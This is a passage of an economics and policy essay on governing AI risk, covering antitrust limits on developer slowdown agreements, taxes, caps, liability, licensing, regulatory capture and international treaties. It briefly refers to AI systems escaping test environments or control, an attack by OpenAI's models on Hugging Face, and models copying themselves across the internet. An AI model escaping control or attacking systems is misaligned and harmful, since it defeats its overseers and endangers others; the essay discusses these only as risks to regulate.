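The case is at an early stage, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December. A court deciding whether to dismiss it would probably consider whether the public statements make an agreement plausible. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim in a separate suit by ChatGPT users. That claim was about Microsoft making OpenAI use only its cloud, so the ruling offers little guidance on an alleged pact between rivals.

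### Three earlier agreements about technology

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the devices without charge. According to the government, they had also agreed to fit new devices only on dates that suited all of them, so that none would gain by cleaning up its cars first. In 1964, they told California that exhaust controls would have to wait for the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers proved able to fit their own on the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to agree on such delays.

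The European Commission approved a different kind of agreement in 1999. Members of CECED, the household appliance trade association, made or imported more than 90% of the washing machines sold in the European Union. They agreed to stop supplying the least energy-efficient models, which made up about a tenth of sales. The Commission accepted that this restricted competition and would make some machines more expensive. But it calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and that the environmental benefit to society was worth more than seven times the extra cost. The approval ran only until the end of 2001.

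In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had met for years to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. All three could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. For example, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, which limited how much liquid a car could use between refills. They hadn't fixed prices, and this was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

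| Agreement | What the companies held back | Effect on harm to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers, 1969 | Pollution controls | More pollution | Settlement banning such agreements |
| CECED, 1999 | Inefficient washing machines | Less pollution | Approval for a limited time |
| German carmakers, 2021 | Better exhaust cleaning | More pollution | €875 million in fines |

The outcomes of these cases tracked how each agreement affected outsiders. An agreement to slow AI development would resemble CECED if it held back dangerous capabilities, and the car cases if it held back safeguards. A single agreement could do both. If developers adopted a common safety standard but also agreed not to adopt or advertise anything stricter, they would repeat what the German carmakers did. A safety standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to exceed it.

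CECED is still an imperfect precedent for AI. Official energy labels already measured the harm from washing machines, whereas estimates of AI risk differ enough to change the sign of the result in the first table. The washing machine makers also went on competing over price, design and even efficiency, while AI developers would be limiting the thing they compete on most. Finally, European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if, among other conditions, consumers get a fair share of the benefits, but the Sherman Act has no such clause.

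### Five tests

The first thing to check is who sets the limit. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, but they gain from a limit stricter than is best for the public, as the patent race shows. If a public body sets the limit using the developers' evidence, the developers cannot choose the most profitable level. The White House accord leaves standards to meetings of the companies. It sets no limit on development, which lowers the legal risk, but regular meetings give rivals opportunities to discuss other things.

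The agreement should also not cover prices or customers. A safety auditor needs to know whether a company exceeded its limit, but has no reason to tell rivals the company's prices or the release date of its next model. Prices can help show whether an agreement is a cartel. Suppose a developer uses half of its 100,000 chips for research and half to serve customers. Capping research at 20% of its chips would free 30,000, enough to serve 60% more requests. An honest slowdown should therefore increase the supply of existing models, which a cartel would restrict. If prices rose and the freed chips stood idle, the agreement would look much more like a cartel. This check is imperfect because new models push down the price of old ones, and even an honest slowdown would delay that drop.

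One test is whether newcomers can join on the same terms. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of research computing and a smaller rival uses 20. If each has to halve its use, the limits are 50 and 10, and the leader keeps its five-to-one advantage for as long as the agreement lasts. Cartels usually set quotas in this proportional way. A common ceiling of 50 would slow the leader just as much but let the rival grow from 20 to 50. Deposits need the same care, because an amount Google would barely notice could keep a start-up out.

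An analyst should then look for a narrower rule with the same safety benefit, as a plaintiff would under the rule of reason. If the danger is that models escape from test environments, shared security standards may be enough. If one model shows a dangerous ability, a pause on that line of work restricts competition less than a cap on all research. Courts are more lenient when a restraint is a necessary part of a useful joint project. A short pause while several developers investigate a fault together is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general promise to go slowly.

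Finally, the agreement should have an end. Competition authorities like expiry dates, as the CECED approval shows, but a known end date weakens a self-enforcing agreement. The agreement can meet both needs if the legal permission and the limit end separately. The permission could lapse every year unless an outside body renewed it, while the limit would last until developers met a safety threshold.

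The extended accord suggested earlier would include auditors, deposits and a ceiling on research computing. By these tests, its one serious fault is that the signatories would choose the ceiling themselves. If a regulator set the ceiling, applied it equally and reviewed it every year, the agreement would be much easier to defend as policy, though the companies would still need legal protection.

### Six ways to make cooperation lawful

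Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. This would remove the threat of damages and could make a slowdown contract enforceable in court, so a company that cheated would owe its rivals money. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption, but the companies may want more. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.

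Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. In September, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

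Ferguson's suspicion has an economic basis, since rules that burden newcomers and an agreement that restrains rivals could together protect the leading companies from competition. But asking for both doesn't prove bad faith, because companies that sincerely feared a catastrophe would do the same, since an agreement could start sooner than a law. The terms they would accept are better evidence. A company that wanted safety more than protection from competition should accept a limit that a regulator sets and that lets smaller rivals catch up.

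Felstead (2026) proposes more limited changes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, starting from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law makes courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can cut damages from triple to single. It already suits joint safety testing but expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would extend it to output limits demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, through a transparent, time-limited process open to review.

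Whether damages are triple or single can determine whether companies sign an agreement. In the first table, the companies gain $2 billion from the slowdown and subscribers lose $6 billion. If subscribers had a 20% chance of winning a lawsuit, the companies would expect to pay $3.6 billion in triple damages and would refuse to sign. With single damages, they would expect to pay $1.2 billion and would sign. They would also sign in the bottom row, where the slowdown makes society worse off. The review in Felstead's proposal matters because lower damages encourage both good and bad agreements.

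Felstead also suggests an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. This exemption is easier to justify because sharing information restricts nobody's output. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased models.

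The FTC and the Justice Department could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of exemptions may not extend to guidance. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Neither guidelines nor a letter would have stopped *Buist*, because they don't bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or foreign authorities.

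Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon be asked to weigh many other social goals. The same respondent preferred guidance partly because new technology could make rules written by Congress obsolete. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so this isn't a representative poll of the profession, but it suggests that opposition to an exemption isn't confined to the companies' critics.

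One of the Chamber's respondents thought a standards body could handle safety within existing law. Such bodies work best when outsiders have real votes, and even then rivals can capture them. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire risk, but they were also protecting their sales. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the antitrust laws applied to their conduct. A body dominated by the leading AI developers could exclude rivals in the same way, for example by adopting a test that open-weight models cannot pass.

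A binding public rule avoids most of these problems. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also prefers legislation, and told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

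| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by Congress | Companies could make a slowdown contract without federal antitrust liability | Abuse of a broad exemption; foreign law |
| Amended research act | Rule of reason and single damages for a pause | Companies could still lose in court |
| Agency guidance | Companies would know what the agencies accept | Private and state lawsuits |
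| Business review letter | The same, for one plan | Private and state lawsuits; a change of policy |
| Standards body | Shared tests with outside votes | Capture; limits on speed remain risky |
| Binding public rule | No agreement between rivals needed | Whether legislators choose a good rule |

Guidance is probably enough for tests, incident reports and security standards, because courts would likely apply the rule of reason to them. A limit on speed needs a statute, which could be either a narrow exemption supervised by a public body or a rule that binds every developer, including those that refuse to sign anything. The exemption would be quicker to write, but under the rule companies also wouldn't have to negotiate with each other about how fast to compete. They would still lobby over its terms, and the leaders may favour expensive requirements. A safety procedure that costs $50 million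 a year takes 0.5% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, and half the revenue of one with $100 million.

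## Choosing between taxes, caps, liability and licences

A government that wants AI developers to take fewer risks can tax or cap dangerous activities, make developers pay for any harm they cause, or require them to get a licence first. The choice depends on what the regulator knows, how steeply the danger rises as the activity increases, and whether anyone could pay for the damage afterwards.

### Charging for expected harm

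In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. The developer discussed earlier can earn $1 billion by releasing a model two months early, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a $400 billion accident. It would bear $30 billion of the damage, so the expected harm to others is 1% of $370 billion, or $3.7 billion. If early release is taxed by that amount, the developer waits. A rival that could earn $6 billion would pay the tax and release early. On these numbers that is the right result, because its gain exceeds the total expected harm of $4 billion. The regulator does not need to know what either company would earn.

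A government setting a tax has to estimate the harm and then tax something it can measure, such as the number of calculations in a training run. *Position* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order both used training computation as a proxy for risk. The paper argues for taxing tokens instead, because they track the economic value that AI displaces more steadily. That may suit a tax meant to replace lost revenue, but taxing the tokens that companies sell would do little about catastrophic risk. It would make serving customers more expensive and leave internal research untaxed, so developers would have a reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

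A tax on research computing avoids that mistake but has other problems. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include leakage, where the taxed activity moves elsewhere. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that such a tax could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Slower development is part of the purpose here, but the objection about competitiveness matters because a tax that only moves training runs abroad does not reduce the risk.

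Mowshowitz argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a tax on computing power would delay AI development only briefly unless it were very large, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If the price fell by 40% a year, a tax that raised it by half would be offset in about ten months. A tax also would not stop an AI system that had already escaped control.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

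If a regulator knew everything, it could get the same result from a tax or a cap. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure what restraint would cost the companies. A tax fixes the price of an extra unit and lets the quantity vary, while a cap fixes the quantity and lets the cost vary. The expected advantage of the tax is approximately

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

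Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost of restraint, the cost of giving up one more unit. C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as companies give up more. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit of restraint changes, which is negative because each further unit given up prevents less harm than the last. The cap is better when B″ is larger in absolute value than C″.

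Suppose the regulated activity is research computing. At 50 units, the regulator expects an extra unit to be worth $50 million to developers and to do $50 million of harm. The value of an extra unit to developers falls by $1 million with each unit used, so C″ is 1. The regulator's estimate of that value may be $10 million too high or too low. The regulator can cap computing at 50 units or tax it at $50 million per unit. Under the tax, developers will use 40 units if the estimate is too high and 60 if it is too low.

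| Harm from an extra unit | Ideal use | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $50 million | 40 or 60 units | 0 | $50 million | +$50 million |
| Rises by $1 million per unit | 45 or 55 units | $25 million | $25 million | 0 |
| Rises by $4 million per unit | 48 or 52 units | $160 million | $10 million | −$150 million |

In the last row, developers who value computing highly use 60 units under the tax. They pay only $50 million for the final unit, which does $90 million of harm. Weitzman gives the example of a river, where harm rises steeply when there is just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming. For AI, harm might rise steeply when a developer uses enough computing to produce a model it can't contain.

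Such a threshold justifies a cap only if the regulator has some idea of where it lies. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 1,000 units, each extra unit in that range would add the same expected harm, as in the first row, and the tax would be the better choice.

A technical breakthrough, by contrast, favours a cap, because it may make computing both more valuable to developers and more dangerous. If harm in the first row rose or fell by $10 million whenever the value did, the ideal amount would always be 50 units. The cap would then lose nothing, while the tax would lose $50 million. Weitzman adds a term to the formula for this case. The term probably matters for AI, where capability is the source of both profit and danger.

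When there are several developers, a tax also allocates computing to those who value it most. A cap does the same if its permits can be traded. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends the EU's carbon market as a model. Regulators there handed out too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. However, a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas one developer that bought everybody's permits could train a far more dangerous model than any developer could with only its own share. A market in computing permits would therefore also need a ceiling for each developer.

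Weitzman assumed that the regulator can assign probabilities to the possible costs. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, points out that climate scientists often can't estimate these probabilities, and AI researchers are even less able to. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, therefore looked for the policy with the best worst-case result. They found that it is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast a technology can scale up and is revised by the regulator as evidence arrives.

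A cap can work better than a tax when a company knows more than the regulator. The company usually learns about its technology first, and it is less cautious than society because it doesn't bear all the harm. If it goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint. If it wants to go faster, the regulator can't tell whether it has good news or is being reckless. A cap keeps it to the limit, whereas a tax would let it go faster by paying. The argument is weaker if the company is more cautious than society, for example because it fears lawsuits over a useful product.

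A regulator also has to decide what to cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares a limit on the monthly hazard with rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power, such as a compulsory safety share. Fixed shares make the dates of new models predictable but let the risk vary with the success of safety research. A hazard limit makes the risk predictable but lets the dates vary with that success.

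A government may be unable to promise both low risk and a short delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous for a risk limit close to 1% a month. Even if developers used every chip for safety, they would need about 17 months to close that gap. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep to the limit without delaying development by more than a year.

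### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability makes a company pay after harm occurs, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance. The company does that, and it usually knows its models best. But it can't pay more than it owns, a limit the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm to society by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. But a developer with only $100 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just $0.5 billion, so it declines. It would need at least $400 billion at stake to justify the expense. Google might take the precaution, but a start-up would not, and a large company could limit its potential losses by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with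 few assets.

A negligence rule, under which developers pay only if they skipped a worthwhile precaution, is somewhat stronger. Taking the precaution then removes the developer's whole 1% risk of ruin. Removing that risk is worth $1 billion to the developer, and the amount it must have at stake falls to $200 billion. But the court has to know which precautions were worthwhile, and in a new field it may not.

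Compulsory insurance adds the insurer's money to what the developer can pay in damages. If the law required $500 billion of cover, the precaution would cut a fair premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, saving the developer more than the precaution costs. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful. The insurer must also be able to pay claims, which is doubtful at $500 billion. The United States makes nuclear plant operators buy insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, but the law also limits their total liability.

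The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. In the example, a catastrophe would leave $900 billion unpaid, an expected loss of $9 billion. The same weaknesses might also create a 20% chance of a small accident costing $100 million. If a court added $45 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay $9 billion for the risk of the large one. A precaution that halves both chances would then save the developer about $5 billion, the same as its value to society.

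Weil's proposal is meant for events like the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. But a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and developers would have strong reasons to hide small accidents. The award might also be unconstitutional in the United States, because it is 450 times the actual damage and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be acceptable.

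Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone or destroyed the courts, so only payments due beforehand, such as taxes, insurance premiums and damages for near misses, could deter a developer from risking one.

Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. This suggests that companies respond to liability, but it doesn't show whether the missing implants would have helped or harmed patients.

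### Going slowly while harms are still unknown

Taxes and liability adjust incentives, but a government may also want to wait until it knows more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors can safely adopt the new technology.

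Their example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half the sectors that have adopted the technology unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The best policy delays full adoption for about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and for almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

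Faster growth leads to slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and society may be unable to escape it. The same reasoning determines the tax that would make companies wait:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g)

Here μ is the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The yearly damage to society is δQ, where Q is the technology's quality, and the company bears γQ. The discount rate is ρ and the growth rate is g. With the starting numbers above, a discount rate of 4%, δ = 4 and γ = 2, the tax is 71% of a sector's output when growth is 2.6% and 500% when growth is 3.8%. The tax rises mostly because ρ − g shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2. The long delays are therefore sensitive to small changes in ρ and g, which economists can't measure precisely.

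A single tax rate also has the weakness of delaying adoption in the sectors where companies themselves have most to lose, which may not be the sectors where society has most to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. In such cases, banning the most dangerous uses until a set date can work better than taxing everyone at the same rate.

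If people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. Gans makes this point in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenging the assumption behind the case for waiting that society learns at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse course. It seems right for biased hiring software, which a company can switch off, but it is a poor argument for releasing a model that might copy itself across the internet.

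Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, object to taxes because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and its developer would owe that amount in tax if the harm occurred. If the developer thinks the chance is only 1%, it expects to pay $1 billion, so it releases the model for a $5 billion profit even though the expected harm is $10 billion. The economists propose that the regulator first decide whether the model can go straight to the public or needs a trial with limited users (a sandbox), and then approve or withdraw it based on the results of any trial.

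The value of a licence depends on how accurate its test is. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, it will block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If each blocked safe model costs society $1 billion, the test is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do more than about $5.4 billion of harm. Licences therefore suit catastrophic risks much better than ordinary ones.

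### Weighing growth against survival

All these instruments need a target, and setting it means deciding how much risk is acceptable. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares faster growth with the chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If another year of AI development raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption and the year is worthwhile. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, and development should stop at once.

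At a 1% annual risk, when to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as people get richer, and society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

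Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth alone justifies little risk. Longer lives justify more. In the last column, AI lowers the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and people would accept a substantial risk of death in exchange.

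The table compares having AI with never having it, but most policies only affect when it arrives. If AI would halve the death rate, delaying it by a year would lead to extra deaths equal to about 0.5% of the population. For people alive today, ignoring other benefits, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly half a percentage point. In Gan's model of three racing developers, a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A reader who thinks the total risk is well below 1% should conclude that the delay is not worthwhile.

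Jones also counts extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Many people think it is much worse because it would also prevent all future generations, so they would accept less risk than the table allows.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. The baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, roughly $13,000 per American per year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

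Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The figure of 15.8% therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, but the conclusion that governments should spend far more than they do is fairly robust. The model also assumes that money can buy effective research immediately, when in practice training new researchers takes time.

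*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It argues that economists should examine what such a system would gain by helping or harming them. If they found strong incentives to help, the estimated risk and the spending it justifies would both fall.

### Subsidising safety research

Published safety research is a public good. If a new method for detecting deception in models cost $300 million and was worth $100 million to each of five developers, none would fund it alone, although together they would gain $200 million, not counting the benefit to the public. A tax on dangerous activity can't fully solve this problem, because it rewards a developer for making its own models safer but not for helping its rivals do the same.

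Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The two measures complement each other, since the tax discourages risky development and the research makes development safer. Subsidising safety research without the tax may reduce risk less than expected, because developers in Gan's model of the AI race speed up when safety research becomes more productive.

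*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that subsidising computing power for safety work can create moral hazard, because developers can also use it to build stronger models. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for published results, or by funding universities and non-profits that don't train frontier models.

### Where current laws and proposals fit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These transparency laws require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. They set no tax, cap or licence, and California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far too little to change a decision worth billions. Their main use is to supply the information that every stronger instrument needs.

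The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But developers don't need approval before releasing a model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds a gap in the duty to report serious incidents, because the act defines these for AI systems and not for the general-purpose models underneath them. A developer might be able to argue that a model's escape during training didn't count as a serious incident.

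Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed what amounts to a licence. Models above a computing threshold would need independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei compared this to aircraft certification, and said tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material.

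A licence to release a model doesn't cover models that developers use internally, and an agreement that limits only releases has the same gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. This could cover internal models and would avoid arguments about whether a modified model is a new one.

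The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would set a cap of zero. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. In Weitzman's terms, a cap of zero is right if even the first unit is likely to do more harm than good. Jones's table would support such a cap for γ = 2 if the chance of extinction were above 4.9% and AI did nothing to lengthen lives. The list of precursor traits might also cover models already in use, and banning those would take away benefits people have now. Reason magazine's headline in November was that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument favours a limit that changes with the evidence, so a ban would be easier to defend if it specified what evidence would justify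 lifting it.

### When regulation serves the regulated

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of seeking strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. *Why They Disagree* reports that some sceptics argue fear of AI doom can be used to control regulation.

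Regulatory capture is more likely when a few companies gain a lot and many people each lose a little. If a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings three developers $300 million each, the developers will pay for lobbyists, while few households will spend even an hour opposing it. So few companies develop frontier AI that this is a real danger. Each member of the public also bears only a small share of catastrophic risk, so a captured regulator may be too lax as easily as too strict.

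An agency that relies on developers for its data, its technical staff and its employees' next jobs will find it hard to refuse them. This is a serious problem in AI, because the company that built a model often holds the best evidence about it.

Discretion adds to the danger, because officials can hide a favour more easily in a judgement than in a number. Licences are therefore the most exposed of the four instruments, since officials decide case by case who may compete. A tax at a published rate leaves less room for favours, although companies can lobby for exemptions. Under a cap, companies fight over who gets the permits, and governments have often given carbon permits to existing polluters for free. The courts that decide liability are harder to capture because no single agency hears every case, but companies can ask legislators to limit damages. Weitzman notes that it also matters who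 sets the tax or cap. If an executive agency sets the tax and the legislature sets the cap, the tax is more flexible but more vulnerable to special interests.

Amodei's plan has some protection, because it limits the blocking power to the four dangers and calls for safeguards against political favouritism. The computing threshold would also spare most small companies if it rose as computing got cheaper. The plan's weakest point is that it allows private organisations to do the testing. Like the auditors of a slowdown agreement, these testers would need to be paid from a common fund and appointed by someone other than the developers.

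Fixed requirements can favour the leading companies even if nobody intends it. Amodei warns that with a rigid list, rules that hardly matter can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, and says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own safety policy. A large company can bear that waste more easily than a small one. Some of this waste would disappear if the law made each requirement expire unless the regulator showed that the requirement had caught real problems. Anyone who wanted to keep a useless barrier would also have to defend it in public.

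## Extending the analysis to rival states

A tax, cap or licence works because a government can make companies obey it. No authority can make the United States and China obey a limit. They would have to agree on one, and each would have to prefer keeping it to breaking it, as companies must when no court will enforce their contract.

Governments differ from companies in ways that mostly make coordination harder. They can legally withdraw from their promises. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Governments also compete for military power, so they may fear defeat more than a company fears losing customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

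Governments can also hide more than firms can. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then ran a large weapons programme partly in closed cities that most maps left out. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories because they use so much power, but a government can put them on a military base.

States have one advantage in that they can order every developer in the country to slow down. But a new government may cancel the order, so a rival state has to judge both whether the current leaders mean it and how long it will last.

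### Why valuable treaties can attract few members

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much countries can achieve through treaties that no third party enforces. In the simplest version of the theory, a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose ten countries can each choose to show restraint. A country that does so loses 10, but its restraint is worth 4 to every country, including itself. Treaty members restrain themselves only if doing so benefits them as a group. With two members, each would lose 10 and get 8 in return, so they do nothing. With three, each gets 12, for a net gain of 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and it would lose that gain, so it stays. A fourth country already gets 12 without restraining itself. If it joined, it would get 16 but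 lose 10, leaving it with only 6, so it stays out.

| Value of one country's restraint to each country | Stable number of members | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 300 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When restraint is very valuable, a few countries will practise it for their own sake, and the rest, knowing this, can stay out of the treaty. All ten join only when the treaty would collapse if any one of them left, and in those cases there is little to gain. Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concludes that three countries are too many for some problems while 200 are few for others, and that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain global cooperation only when the gains are small.

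The theory gives more reason for optimism when only two countries are involved. Suppose each country's restraint costs it 10 and benefits both countries by 6 each. Neither would act alone, but each gains 2 if both act. Since the treaty ends if either leaves, neither can free-ride on the other. Free-riding becomes possible with a third country, which would gain 12 from the other two countries' restraint without restraining itself.

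AI also differs from pollution because a country outside the treaty might overtake its members or cause the catastrophe itself. If one reckless country can undo everyone else's restraint, a treaty among three of the ten achieves nothing, and each of the ten knows that the treaty will fail without its participation. The problem is then a stag hunt, which is easier to solve than free-riding if all ten fear the catastrophe enough, but impossible to solve if one of them doesn't.

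Members can also penalise countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In the first row of the table, an outsider saves 6 by staying out. If it loses 1 for each member that restricts trade with it, it does better to join once there are seven members. A clause that brought the treaty into force only once seven countries had joined would help them reach that number. An AI treaty could restrict outsiders' access to advanced chips in the same way.

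### Cooperating to avoid an unknown threshold

Fear of a catastrophe might keep countries to a treaty even if there is no penalty for breaking it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. Before buying any chips, the students announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own.

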